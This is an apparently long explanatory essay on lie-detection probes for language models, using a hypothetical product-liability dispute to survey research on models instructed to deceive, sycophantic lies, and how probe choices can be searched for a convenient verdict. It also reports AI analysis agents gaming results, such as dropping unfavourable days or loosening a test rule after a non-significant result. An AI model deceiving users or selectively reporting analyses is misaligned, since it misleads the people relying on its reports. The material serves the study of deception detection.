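The most serious weakness is that the prompt states the bit, so a probe that recovers it at the end of the prompt may be reading a retained copy of the input. The inferred-bit version partly addresses this. In a Gemma model instructed to deceive, a probe trained on both roles does no better than guessing in the first 16 layers but ranks the trials perfectly at later ones, whereas layer 4 is already enough when the prompt states the bit. The delay suggests that the probe reads something the model computed. However, none of the models deceived reliably in this version, and three attempts to train one to do so by reward failed.

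Jayabahu also tested only single-token answers, not long replies like those in a shop's chat log. The comparison between 0.006 and 1.000 is uneven because the better probe had about 700 training examples and the worse one about 350. Jayabahu ran no comparison with equal numbers, so the results don't show how much of the improvement comes from separating the labels and how much from the extra data.

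The records also don't preserve the exact examples used to train the frozen probe. Other researchers can repeat the experiment, but they can't inspect the probe that produced the 0.986. An expert witness whose records had the same gap would have trouble answering the opposing side's questions about the probe.

A probe can detect information that does not influence the model's answer. Jayabahu shifted the reward-trained Gemma model's activations along the direction learned from both roles, but at the strengths tested, this made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful.

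### Instructions, lies and text the model did not write

Many deception probes are trained on labels that come from instructions. The analyst tells the model to be honest in half the examples and dishonest in the other half, then trains the probe to tell the halves apart. The resulting probe might detect lies, or it might detect only the instruction to lie.

Jayabahu gives a formula for how often these two labels agree on trials where the dishonest instruction calls for a lie:

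agreement = ½ × [(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

Here d_honest is the share of answers that are false under the honest instruction, and d_deceptive is the share that are false under the deceptive one. If the model always obeys, the shares are 0 and 1, the agreement is 100%, and no training example separates lying from being told to lie. Llama-3.1-8B did not always obey in the game. Its shares were 0.118 and 0.688, so the labels agreed about 78.5% of the time. The remaining 21.5% of cases are useful for finding out what the probe detects. Researchers can calculate the agreement from the model's answers alone, before training any probe.

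The ambiguity also arises when researchers write the model's replies for it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a deception probe on true facts inserted as the model's replies after an honest or dishonest instruction, so the training replies contained no lies. Jayabahu built a similar test with inserted replies that did not mention the bit, which again left no lie for a probe to detect. A probe could still identify the instruction, with an AUROC of 0.989 to 1.000 when the test trials reused games from training and 0.66 to 0.95 on new games and new wordings. In an expert's report, those scores would look like impressive results for a lie detector.

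Researchers call inserted text "off-policy" and text that the model generated itself "on-policy". *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (Kirch et al., 2026) examines the difference. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) cites that paper for the point that probes can perform well on familiar data but unreliably on other data. Panfilov and colleagues, whose work Jayabahu reviews, applied probes trained on instructed, off-policy data to models that deceived without instruction. The probes worked in one model but failed in another, whose reasoning and final answer diverged.

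Hopkins and colleagues tested whether training on a model's own lies solves the problem. They collected these on-policy lies in 12 settings, including denied abilities and answers changed to please a user. They then fine-tuned models to detect the lies, which adjusts the models' own weights instead of training a separate probe. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training, but reached only about 0.70 to 0.75 on other types, barely better than asking the model. The detectors seemed to learn the surface form of each setting. For instance, training on denials of one ability helped with denials of another, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play.

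On-policy data is also harder to label, because somebody has to decide which replies were lies. When Hopkins and colleagues had another model review their first set of labels, about 25% of them changed. Off-policy statements about cities don't have this difficulty. A battery expert who trains on the assistant's past replies gets more realistic examples, but has to make hundreds of judgements about what the assistant represented as true, which is the question in dispute.

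### Five kinds of truth and a sixth kind of lie

Ying and colleagues measured how far a probe's training subject limits it. They prepared statements of five kinds:

- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
- logical (if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C)
- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor")
- ethical (whether an action, such as telling a jury the correct information, is wrong)

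In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one kind of statement worked well on the others. For example, a probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts.

The probes failed on sycophantic lies, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user. Ying and colleagues asked the model science questions, first alone and then with a biography of a supposed expert who preferred a certain answer. If the model abandoned its original answer for the expert's, they counted the reply as a lie. They paired each lie with an honest counterpart, which used the same question and biography but had the expert prefer the model's original answer. On these pairs, probes trained on the five kinds of truth had an AUROC of about 0.55, close to guessing.

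This matters for the battery sentence because customers often reveal the answer they hope for. "Has this battery been recalled?" is neutral, but "This battery hasn't been recalled, has it?" invites agreement. A probe trained on facts might work on a reply to the first question and be nearly useless on an identically worded reply to the second.

Ying and colleagues then trained one probe on all the kinds of truth and lying together. It did about as well on each kind, including sycophantic lies, as the best specialized probe. They conclude that the model has both general and narrow truth directions, and that training on a single subject tends to find a blend of the two that doesn't always transfer. A failed transfer therefore doesn't prove that the general direction is missing. But the joint probe was trained on sycophantic lies, so its success doesn't show that it would catch kinds of lies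 missing from its training data. Ying and colleagues warn that new types of deception may evade even broadly trained detectors.

Their search for a layer, a probe type and a way of combining tokens also depended on the data. In the last stage, they chose between six strengths of regularization, a penalty that keeps a probe's weights small. At every stage they optimized the average transfer between the ordinary kinds of truth, and the score did not include sycophantic lies. A different set of statements could have led them to a different layer or probe type, so an expert who chooses the training data may also be indirectly choosing the rest of the specification.

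Regularization affected one of Ying and colleagues' findings. In Llama models, sycophantic lies were further from other kinds of falsehood in the chat version than in the base version (the model before it learns to act as an assistant). For the largest Llama model, probes trained on four of the kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version and 0.62 in the chat version. In two pairs of Qwen models, this difference appeared only when they raised the regularization penalty from 0.0001 to 1, which they disclose in an appendix. Few readers would think to ask about the penalty, and an expert could adjust it without mentioning it.

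### Repairing narrow training data

A change in style can hurt a probe's performance as badly as a change in subject matter. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested deception probes in Gemma 3 models with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. The probes had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on clean data, but their performance collapsed when the same material appeared in different styles. After Kumar added varied styles to the training data, the average AUROC was between 0.979 and 0.983 on styles not included in training. Kumar attributes the original failure to narrow training data, not to an inherent limit of linear probes.

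A narrow training set may already contain what the probe needs, so adding data isn't the only possible repair. Yoo and Skapars trained a probe in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on role-played deception and tested it on three other sets of deceptive replies. Its AUROCs were 0.874 and 0.706 on two sets about insider trading and 0.606 on deliberate underperformance. They then broke the training activations down into principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, and used labelled examples from each test set to find useful groups of 8 to 15 components. Training the probe on the same role-play data, restricted to these components, raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.929 on one of the insider-trading sets and from 0.606 to 0.832 on underperformance.

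Ordinary training had missed these components. The original probe gave the most weight to components that were mostly tied to surface features of the role-play data. Yoo and Skapars also had a language model pick promising components from their descriptions, without using any test data. This recovered 78% of the improvement on the insider-trading set but only 25% on underperformance. An expert also has to choose the components, so two experts with identical training data could end up with different probes.

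A more targeted repair is to find out which other properties coincide with truth in the training data and add examples where they don't. Von Klinski and colleagues compared published probes that differed mainly in their training data. They suspected that many of the probes tracked whether a reply followed instructions or how likely the model was to produce it, since a well-behaved model's true replies usually follow instructions and are also more probable.

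They train their own probe on simple facts and "forced-opposite" questions. For example, the system prompt might tell the model to always answer "No", and the user then asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data includes both replies and labels "Yes" as honest, even though it breaks the instruction and is very unlikely. These questions serve the same purpose as Jayabahu's rival trials.

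The table shows AUROCs in Llama 3.3 70B, with correct answers as the positive class. In the persona test, true and false answers both come after an instruction to play a character with mistaken views, so the instruction doesn't distinguish them. In the likelihood test, a points game makes the false answer more probable. In the format test, described earlier, only the false answer complies with an instruction about brackets.

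| Training data | Persona | Likelihood | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts, affirmative and negated | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.105 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompts | 0.901 | 0.639 | 0.032 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" after instructed lies | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.141 |
| Simple facts plus forced-opposite questions | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The dataset in the second row is the largest that von Klinski and colleagues compared, with 129,776 replies, but its probe is almost perfectly inverted on the format test. More data doesn't help if truth and obedience coincide throughout it. The perfect scores in the last row are less impressive than they look, because von Klinski and colleagues designed the training questions with these confusions in mind. The persona result is stronger evidence, since the training data contained no personas.

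Researchers cannot be sure they have found every factor that coincides with truth in a probe's training data. Von Klinski and colleagues tested the "Did you lie?" probe in Gemma 4 31B for three specific confusions. It passed all three tests, with AUROCs of at least 0.990, but scored 0.171 on the persona test. They infer that another, unidentified factor also coincides with truth in the probe's training data.

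### Choosing the mixture

Narrow training data causes many of these failures, so the obvious remedy is to train on as many kinds of example as possible. Hollinsworth and colleagues built a training set of 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, mostly existing datasets with an added follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?". Although the probed models had written almost none of it, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 at detecting when an AI agent was working on a hidden task, and the probes were still improving as the training data grew to the full set.

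This is good evidence that a broad mixture can make up for off-policy text, at least for that task. It also makes some convenient choices hard to defend. An expert who trained a probe only on affirmative statements about kettles, for example, would have to explain why they didn't use a much broader public dataset.

Hopkins and colleagues, however, combined several kinds of lie in the training data and saw no improvement on the kinds they had left out. *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026) concludes that deception is too varied for a universal detector and recommends specialized probes, each trained with prompts for a particular threat. A battery expert could therefore cite published support for training on either a broad mixture or a narrow set of statements about product recalls.

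Two experts who agree to train on a broad mixture must still choose its contents and their proportions. Suppose an activation has one number for truth (+1 or −1) and another for the prescribed answer (+2 or −2). Both experts train a difference-of-means probe on a mixture of compliant examples, where the two numbers have the same sign, and deceptive examples, where they have opposite signs.

| Share of deceptive examples in training | Weights | Score for a true compliant case | Score for a true deceptive case |
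|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | (2, 1.6) | +5.2 | −1.2 |
| 40% | (2, 0.8) | +3.6 | +0.4 |

Both probes classify compliant cases correctly. On deceptive cases, the probe with 30% in its mixture is always wrong, while the probe with 40% is always right. The result switches at 37.5%, which neither expert could know in advance. Logistic regression with a weak penalty would classify every case correctly with either mixture, so the effect of the proportions also depends on the type of probe.

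Hollinsworth and colleagues reasonably capped each family at 8,000 transcripts, balanced true and false labels exactly, and drew about three-quarters of the set from existing data with follow-up questions. Someone else could raise the cap or leave out the families that least resemble a shop's chat log. The choice of which of the 28 families to include alone allows more than 268 million combinations.

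Most of those combinations might give the same verdict on the battery sentence, and then the choice would hardly matter. The scaling experiment doesn't test this, because Hollinsworth and colleagues took equal numbers from all 28 families each time and changed only the total. To find out, an expert would have to leave out families or change their shares, retrain the probe each time, and check whether the verdict changes.

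## What happens when choices are combined and searched

An expert who changes one choice at a time might find that the verdict on the battery sentence rarely moves. But an expert can also change several choices at once, and the number of combinations grows quickly. For Llama-3.1-8B, a modest list of options might look like this:

| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Every layer | 32 |
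| Token rule | "Recalled", the full stop, mean over the sentence, mean over the reply, maximum | 5 |
| Type of probe | Logistic regression, difference of means, truth and polarity, small neural network | 4 |
| Training set | City facts, product facts, negated product facts, instructed lies, forced-opposite questions, a broad mixture | 6 |
| Threshold | 0.5, 1% false alarms, 5% false alarms | 3 |

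This gives 32 × 5 × 4 × 6 × 3 = 11,520 specifications. If only 1% of them classified the sentence as true, the company's expert would have about 115 to choose from.

Searching all 11,520 specifications takes little compute. The model has to process each training text only once, because the expert can store the activations and reuse them. Changing the threshold doesn't require retraining the probe, so there are only 3,840 probes to train. If each took a second, training them all would take 64 minutes.

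### How the chance of a wrong verdict grows

Suppose the model represents the battery sentence as false, and each specification has a probability p of wrongly returning "represented as true". A specification avoids this error with probability 1 − p. If k specifications err independently of each other, they all avoid it with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one errs is

1 − (1 − p)^k

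With p = 0.05 and k = 20, this probability is 1 − 0.36, or 64%. With five specifications it is 23%, and with 100 it is over 99%. An expert who tries 20 independent analyses and reports whichever suits the client has a 64% chance of finding a wrong verdict to report, and can still truthfully say that each analysis errs only 5% of the time.

Real specifications are not independent, which lowers the figure. If all 20 always gave the same verdict, the chance would stay at 5%. If they formed four independent groups of five, and the specifications within each group always agreed, it would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%.

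Simmons and colleagues simulated 15,000 experiments with no real effect to measure how correlation between tests changes the false positive rate. In one scenario, a researcher measures two outcomes with a correlation of 0.5, then tests each outcome and their average. Three independent tests would give at least one false positive 14.3% of the time. The three correlated tests did so 9.5% of the time, about as often as two independent tests would.

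But correlation doesn't eliminate the problem. Simmons and colleagues also simulated three other habits: adding participants when the first result is not significant, controlling for gender, and dropping one of three experimental conditions. None of the four habits alone raised the false-positive rate above 12.6%, but together they raised it to 60.7%, about the rate that 18 independent tests would produce. With this kind of freedom, Simmons and colleagues obtained a significant result (p = 0.040) from real students for the false claim that listening to "When I'm Sixty-Four" had made them almost a year and a half younger.

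The effect of searching over probe specifications depends largely on whether they fail on the same sentences. Suppose each specification classifies 95% of sentences correctly. If they all fail on the same 5%, perhaps the sarcastic ones, searching among them could not change the verdict on the other 95%. If each fails on a different 5%, their accuracy would be the same, but almost every sentence would have some specification that misclassifies it.

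### The best of many noisy scores

An expert might search for the probe with the highest validation score rather than the one that gives the most convenient verdict. This is more innocent, but the winning score overstates how good the chosen probe is.

Suppose 20 probes all have a true accuracy of 70%, and the expert tests each on 50 labelled statements. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. The best of 20 independent scores is on average about 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the best probe will score about 82%, but it will average only 70% on new statements. With 1,000 test statements, the standard error is smaller and the best probe will score about 73%.

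The usual remedy is to choose the probe on one set of labelled examples and measure its performance on another. A large experiment on deception probes, *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, shows how much difference this makes. In it, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues trained 2,000 probes in Gemma 2 9B to distinguish statements that followed an honest instruction from the same statements after a dishonest one. They varied four things:

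- the training prompt, meaning the pair of instructions (for example, to answer plainly or to tell a white lie that spares someone's feelings)
- the statements, from 12 training sets
- the layer (20, 25 or 31)
- the rule for choosing tokens, with five options.

They compared the default prompt from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues with two other ways of choosing a prompt, and averaged the AUROC over ten sets of honest and deceptive replies.

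| How the probe was chosen | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Default prompt | 0.689 |
| One probe for all ten sets, chosen on held-out examples | 0.721 |
| Best probe for each set, picked after seeing the results | 0.797 |

Choosing the probe on held-out examples gained 0.032 over the default. Choosing it in hindsight, using the test answers, gained 0.108, but nobody could have counted on that gain in advance.

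At least part of the extra gain is real, because different prompts suit different kinds of lie. Natarajan and colleagues split each set in half at random, picked the best of 16 probes on one half and ranked all 16 on the other. The probe they picked also ranked first on the other half in 45% of cases, compared with 6.25% expected by chance, and in the top three in 67%. On instructed lies, the same probe won in all ten random splits. But on a set where models doubled down on lies about well-known facts, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.20. Choosing the best probe in hindsight had raised the AUROC on that set from 0.565 to 0.727, and some of that rise may well have been luck.

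They also tested whether knowing the type of lie beforehand is enough to pick a good probe, using 16 generated test sets, one for each type of deception. The probe trained for the matching type beat the default in 12 of them but ranked in the top three in only eight. An expert who classified a false denial about the battery in advance as an "overt lie" would probably get a better probe than the default, though not reliably the best one.

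### Which choices mattered most

Natarajan and colleagues used analysis of variance to measure how much of the variance in AUROC came from each of the four choices. For example, if one prompt gives AUROCs of 0.50 and 0.52 at two layers, and another gives 0.80 and 0.82 at the same two layers, the prompt accounts for 99.6% of the variance and the layer for 0.4%. The table gives the shares for their own probes and for a repeat of the experiment in Llama 3.3 70B.

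| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Training prompt | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Training statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Token rule | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Everything else | 23.6% | 18.4% |

The proposed explanation is that the prompt determines which kind of deceptive intent the probe learns to detect, while new statements change only the subject matter. On a set of lies about well-known facts, told under pressure, the default prompt gave an AUROC of 0.374, meaning the probe tended to score honest statements as more deceptive than lies. Changing two sentences of the instructions, so that the prompt was about giving the convenient answer instead of the accurate one, raised the AUROC to 0.697, which made the probe moderately useful.

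One of their examples closely resembles the battery case. A prompt told the model to act as a spokesperson for Boeing and protect the company's reputation. An airline executive then asked whether Boeing had known about software problems with the 737 MAX before the crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the default probe flagged the answer as deceptive, while a probe trained with "overt lie" prompts classified it as honest. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the default probe reacts when a model tells the truth in a role that calls for a lie. In a lawsuit over that answer, each side could have cited a probe that supported it, even though both probes used the same layer, tokens and training statements.

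But many of the differently named probes were near-duplicates. The scores of the six probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies had correlations of 0.84 to 0.97 with each other, so agreement among all six about a reply would be little more evidence than the result of one. The 16 deception probes fell into four such clusters, one of which contained a single probe. An expert looking for a different verdict would be more likely to find it by trying a probe from another cluster than by trying another from the same cluster.

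### Why the layer's share is so small

A share of 2.7% seems hard to reconcile with the probes that are inverted at one layer and accurate at another. Part of the explanation is that Natarajan and colleagues tried only three of the model's 42 layers, all between roughly half and three-quarters of the way through, so they couldn't detect inversions in early layers. Their training prompts, by contrast, covered a wide range.

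Averaging can also hide the effect of a choice. Suppose two prompts and two layers give these AUROCs:

| | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Prompt B | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Both layers average 0.5, so the layer's own share of the variance is zero, yet changing the layer reverses the ranking under either prompt. Statisticians call this an interaction. In the Gemma experiment, 23.6% of the variance was not due to any of the four choices alone. That is about four times the combined share of layer, statements and token rule, and some of it could come from interactions.

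The experiment also measured average performance, but the battery experts need one verdict. If two probes each judge 90% of statements correctly and their errors are independent, they will disagree on 18% of statements, so switching probes would reverse those verdicts without changing average accuracy.

The small share is therefore useful to someone choosing among those three layers for a monitor, but it doesn't help an expert defend the choice of layer 7.

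### Many teams, one dataset

No probing study has had dozens of independent experts examine the same disputed statement. Researchers in other fields have run such studies, and the analysts disagreed even though they had no client to please.

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same records of football players and referees and asked them whether referees give more red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. The teams' estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players (an odds ratio of 0.89) to almost three times the odds (2.93), with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The teams controlled for 21 combinations of other factors, such as a player's position or height. Neither the teams' expertise nor their prior beliefs readily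 explained the differences in their estimates.

However, no team found a significant effect in the opposite direction. In the battery case, this would be closer to a split between "represented as false" and "undecided" than to one between "false" and "true".

Brain imaging is a closer parallel to probing, because its analysts also turn a huge array of numbers into a yes-or-no answer through many technical steps. For *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020), Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave 70 teams the brain scans of 108 people who had made decisions about gambles. Each team reported whether the scans supported each of nine hypotheses about activity in particular brain regions. No two teams used the same sequence of steps.

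| Hypotheses | Teams answering "yes" |
|---|---|
| One | 84.3% |
| Five | 21.4% to 37.1% |
| Three | 5.7% |

On average, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority on a hypothesis, and the maximum possible was 50%. Four teams reported support for each of even the three least-supported hypotheses, so someone who wanted a "yes" on any of the nine could have found a research team that reported one.

Most teams had similar maps of brain activity before applying thresholds, but their answers differed. In the largest group of similar maps for the first hypothesis, 38% of teams answered "yes" and the rest "no". Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues applied the same threshold method and the same definition of each brain region to every team's map, and the answers varied about as much as before. When they pooled the maps statistically, they found clear agreement on which regions were active.

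Seven teams' maps for two of the hypotheses showed the opposite pattern to the main group's, much like the output of an inverted probe. At least four of these teams had set up their statistical model incorrectly, so not all of the variation came from defensible choices.

### What the critics say

Kummerfeld and Jones (2023) argue in *One data set, many analysts* that vague questions cause much of the disagreement. A team that controls for a player's position asks whether referees treat similar players differently, while a team that doesn't asks whether dark-skinned players get more red cards for any reason. Both could be right even if their answers differ. The battery experts could disagree for the same reason if one probes whether the model represented the sentence as false and the other probes whether it had an instruction to mislead. A court could remove that disagreement by stating the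 question precisely.

Their second argument concerns competence. They sorted the teams that analysed the football data by how much confidence other teams had in their methods. The odds ratios had a standard deviation of 0.01 among the teams with the top rating and 0.51 among those with the lowest ratings. This is a substantial challenge to Silberzahn and colleagues, who had reported that peer ratings did not account for the variation. The spread in the low-rated group comes largely from one team, whose estimate of 2.93 had a confidence interval from 0.11 to 78.66. Still, the close agreement among the top-rated teams suggests that good analysts with a clear question may differ much less than the headline range implies.

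Agreement between teams also seems to depend on the strength of earlier evidence. In *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*, 38 teams analysed measurements of brain activity made with light. Nearly 80% of them agreed on group-level results, particularly where earlier research strongly supported the hypothesis, as Gelman and Loken would expect.

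*The Failure of Blobology*, a commentary on the 70-team study, points out that requiring yes-or-no answers created some of the divergence between teams. Two teams with nearly equal evidence can give opposite answers if the cutoff falls between their results. This is a fair criticism of the study as a measure of scientific disagreement, but the yes-or-no requirement makes the study more relevant to a lawsuit, where experts must also turn a score into a verdict.

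### AI agents that search

Coordinating 70 teams takes months, but AI agents that write and run their own analysis code can now do similar work in minutes. Several studies in 2026 tested what happens when they do.

In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 150 agents independently tested six hypotheses on the same stock-market data. They disagreed much as human teams do, even though nobody had asked them to favour a side.

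In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) told two groups of agents to analyse the same survey data rigorously, without telling them to aim for a result. One group's instructions included a short paragraph expressing the belief that immigration increases support for the welfare state, and the other group's expressed the opposite belief. In each of ten rounds, an agent tried ten specifications and saw the results. It then picked one of its 100 specifications to report.

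The two groups reported opposing conclusions, with a gap about 72% as large as the one between human researchers with opposing views. Their results were nearly identical in the first round, but the gap widened as the agents explored and again when they chose what to report. Two agents with opposite beliefs gave reasonable-sounding responses to essentially the same negative effect from a simple analysis. The one with the anti-immigration belief took it as evidence, while the other attributed it to differences between countries and added controls.

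Miao and colleagues repeated the test on scrambled data in which immigration had no connection to welfare attitudes, and still found a gap, though a smaller one. Each analysis cost about $1.68 and took 15 minutes.

Reviewers mostly couldn't tell that anything was wrong. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 86% of the 160 reports on four research questions. Statistically trained people reviewed 40 of the reports, and a majority of reviewers passed 78% of those. The reviewers saw only what a published article would summarize, which was the chosen analysis and not the 99 others. An opposing lawyer who receives only the final probe report wouldn't see the other analyses either.

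Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, used AI agents to run almost 5,000 analyses on three datasets, including the football one. They fixed the quantity that each agent had to estimate, which should reduce the problem of vague questions, but conclusions still varied widely. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher when the prompt strongly encouraged agents to look for support than when it described the hypothesis as implausible.

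Merely calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made only a modest difference in their study, whereas in Miao and colleagues' study a stated belief was enough to divide the agents. The amount of searching may explain this contrast, since Miao and colleagues required every agent to try 100 specifications and look at the results as it went.

An agent can also reach a different verdict from nearly the same estimates by changing the rule it uses to judge them. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), one agent supported a hypothesis in 2 of 20 runs under a neutral prompt and in 18 of 20 under a prompt that encouraged confirmation. The share of its estimates that were significant in the predicted direction rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%. In one run, the test required by the agent's plan gave a non-significant result, so the agent used a looser counting rule instead. The equivalent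 for a truth probe is moving the threshold without changing the scores.

These experiments used invented tasks or assigned beliefs, but similar behaviour appears in ordinary work. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps staff analyse tests of product changes. In some sessions, it recommended dropping the days with unfavourable results. Similarly, a battery expert who gives an agent the model, the chat log and the client's position might receive a polished probe report without knowing how many specifications the agent tried.

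### Whether validation solves the problem

One could object that most of the 11,520 specifications are bad and that validation would expose them. A probe should classify labelled statements correctly before anyone trusts its verdict on a disputed one. The football analysts had no labelled answers to check their methods against, so validation should work better for probes than for the many-analyst studies.

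Testing probes on labelled negated statements about products would eliminate the early-layer probes that score negated statements backwards, and testing on labelled shop replies would eliminate many poor thresholds. Auditing also helped with analyses by AI agents. Bertran and colleagues had an AI auditor read each agent's full record, including its code and intermediate results. The auditor rejected 57% of the analyses from agents strongly encouraged to find support, compared with 23% from agents given neutral instructions. This narrowed the differences in the agents' conclusions but did not eliminate them.

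Specifications that pass the same validation test can still disagree, as the refitted and frozen probes in the secret-bit game showed. Suppose validation eliminates 95% of the 11,520 specifications, leaving 576, and 90% of those classify the battery sentence as false. The company's expert still has about 58 validated probes that classify it as true, and can report one of them with an excellent AUROC.

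Validation protects a majority verdict far better than a verdict that one side has picked. Suppose 20 specifications pass validation and each errs on 5% of statements like the disputed one. If each errs on a different 5%, exactly one specification gets each statement wrong, so an expert who is free to choose can always find a wrong verdict. But half or more of the specifications can err together on at most 10% of statements, because otherwise the average error rate would exceed 5%. Even the majority verdict has this protection only if the disputed statement resembles the validation statements.

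The expert also chooses the validation test. Four sets of labelled statements and three pass marks give 12 tests, and a specification that fails one may pass another. Gelman and Loken describe how such choices can change a result without any dishonesty. A study of men's arm size and their attitudes to redistributing wealth used a questionnaire from Denmark on American students. The result was not significant until the researchers removed two questions that they had found to be unreliable for Americans. Removing unreliable questions is good practice, but the researchers might not have looked for any if the first result had been significant.

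A battery expert could do the same with layers by running an extra validation test only if layer 20 gives an unwelcome verdict. The final report could then accurately describe a validated probe and a sound reason for moving to layer 24.

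## Fixing the analysis before the result is seen

An analyst can switch layers after an unwelcome verdict if nobody fixed the layer beforehand. The usual remedy is preregistration, in which the analyst writes down every choice and deposits the dated plan before looking at the result. In Gelman and Loken's notation, preregistration aims to replace φ(y), a set of choices that depends on the data, with a fixed φ.

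### Three times to fix a plan

| Arrangement | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One expert registers a plan before a study | Changing the layer, probe or threshold after the registered run | Trying analyses before registering, or picking a plan that suits the client |
| A standards body fixes a standing protocol before any dispute arises | Fitting the analysis to this sentence or this client | Bias towards whoever wrote it, a poor fit to unusual sentences, and going out of date |
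| Both sides agree on a plan after the dispute begins but before anyone reads the activations | One side choosing alone, or either side fitting the plan to the result | Secret trial runs, and choices whose effect an expert can predict |

The standing protocol protects best against tailoring, because the people who wrote it had never heard of this battery. They may still know which side they would usually be on. Companies that run AI assistants would be the defendants in most such cases. A protocol written by those companies could favour them in every dispute, because a wide "undecided" band tends to help defendants.

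Experts who write the plan together can both see that the sentence contains "not" and insist on testing the probe on negated statements. But the company's expert could also propose layer 7 without running anything, because published results show that probes trained on affirmative statements tend to be inverted on negated ones at that layer. The customer's expert would have to know those results to object.

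### When the analyst already holds the model

Psychologists usually register a plan before they collect the data, so they have no results to look at. In the battery case, the conversation has already happened. The model's weights and the chat log determine the activations, apart from small rounding differences, so anyone who has both can compute a probe's score in seconds.

Suppose the company's expert tries forty probes, finds six that classify the sentence as true, and then registers one of the six. The expert runs the registered analysis and gets "represented as true". The registration is genuine and the expert followed it exactly, but the expert had already seen the result and used it to choose the plan.

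*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that cheap data from language models increase researcher degrees of freedom. It recommends registering in stages, so researchers can develop their prompts before they commit to an analysis. Similarly, a battery expert could develop a probe freely on statements about kettles and lamps, then freeze it before looking at the battery conversation.

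Registering the analysis in advance only works if the expert has no access to the disputed conversation beforehand. If the model is closed, a neutral custodian can hold it and record every run. If anyone can download the weights, the expert can type in the disputed sentence, which both sides already know, and estimate the score fairly well without the log. Registration by one expert then proves very little. A joint plan is somewhat better because the other side has to accept each choice, and a standing protocol is better still.

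*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes registering an analysis for the next language model. This suits research on language models in general, but it doesn't help in a lawsuit about a model that already exists.

### Hashes, deposited code and sealed activations

An analysis plan written only in words leaves some choices open. "A linear probe at a middle layer" could mean any of eight layers, and if five token rules and three thresholds are also possible, the plan would allow 120 specifications. Depositing the code, the training data and the finished probe weights settles most of these choices.

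A hash lets others check that nobody has altered the deposited files. The common SHA-256 function turns any file into a string of 64 characters. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same string. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), a study of a specialized language model, hashed its plan and every script, and its analysis stops if a listed file no longer matches its hash.

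A matching hash doesn't show when the analyst wrote the file. According to the same study, only its own private repository records the time of the freeze, with no independent timestamp. An expert can fix this by sending the hash to the opposing side on the day of the freeze.

A hash also does not show that the plan was the only one. An expert could deposit forty plans and later reveal only the one that worked. A complete public list of plans makes this harder. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) lists its protocols with freeze dates and, for most, part of a hash. The list includes one protocol that the researchers never ran.

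Sealing the data goes further, because it controls what the analyst can see. *Before the Choice* (2026), a probing study, froze its protocol and 16 predictors, then ran the model on 4,800 test cases and stored the activations separately from the correct answers. After checking the hashes, the researchers opened the data once, ran a 30-second evaluation, and did not retrain or change any thresholds afterwards. Sealing did not improve the main probe, which had scored 0.030 during development on a measure where guessing gives about 0.028. A baseline using only the text and the model's choice had scored 0.156.

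Blinding would help with problems during the run. The custodian could mix the battery conversation with 40 similar ones and give each a code number. The people marking where each claim begins and ends would see the text but not the scores. Others would handle the scores, knowing each conversation only by its code number. If the software then produced absurd values, they could fix the bug without knowing whether the fix helped the customer or the company.

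### What happened in other sciences

Psychology provides evidence that fixing a plan in advance changes results. In a Registered Report, reviewers assess the plan and the journal decides whether to publish before anyone knows the outcome. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports with 152 ordinary psychology studies. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary studies and 44% of the Registered Reports.

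Registered Reports, however, both restrict the analyst and stop journals from rejecting disappointing results. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) excluded them and compared 193 ordinary preregistered studies with 193 similar studies that had no preregistration. The average share of positive results was 0.69 in the preregistered studies and 0.68 in the others. The comparison is imperfect because it counted only results tied to registered hypotheses in the preregistered studies, but nearly all reported results in the others. Still, it doesn't support the idea that preregistration alone lowers the share of positive results.

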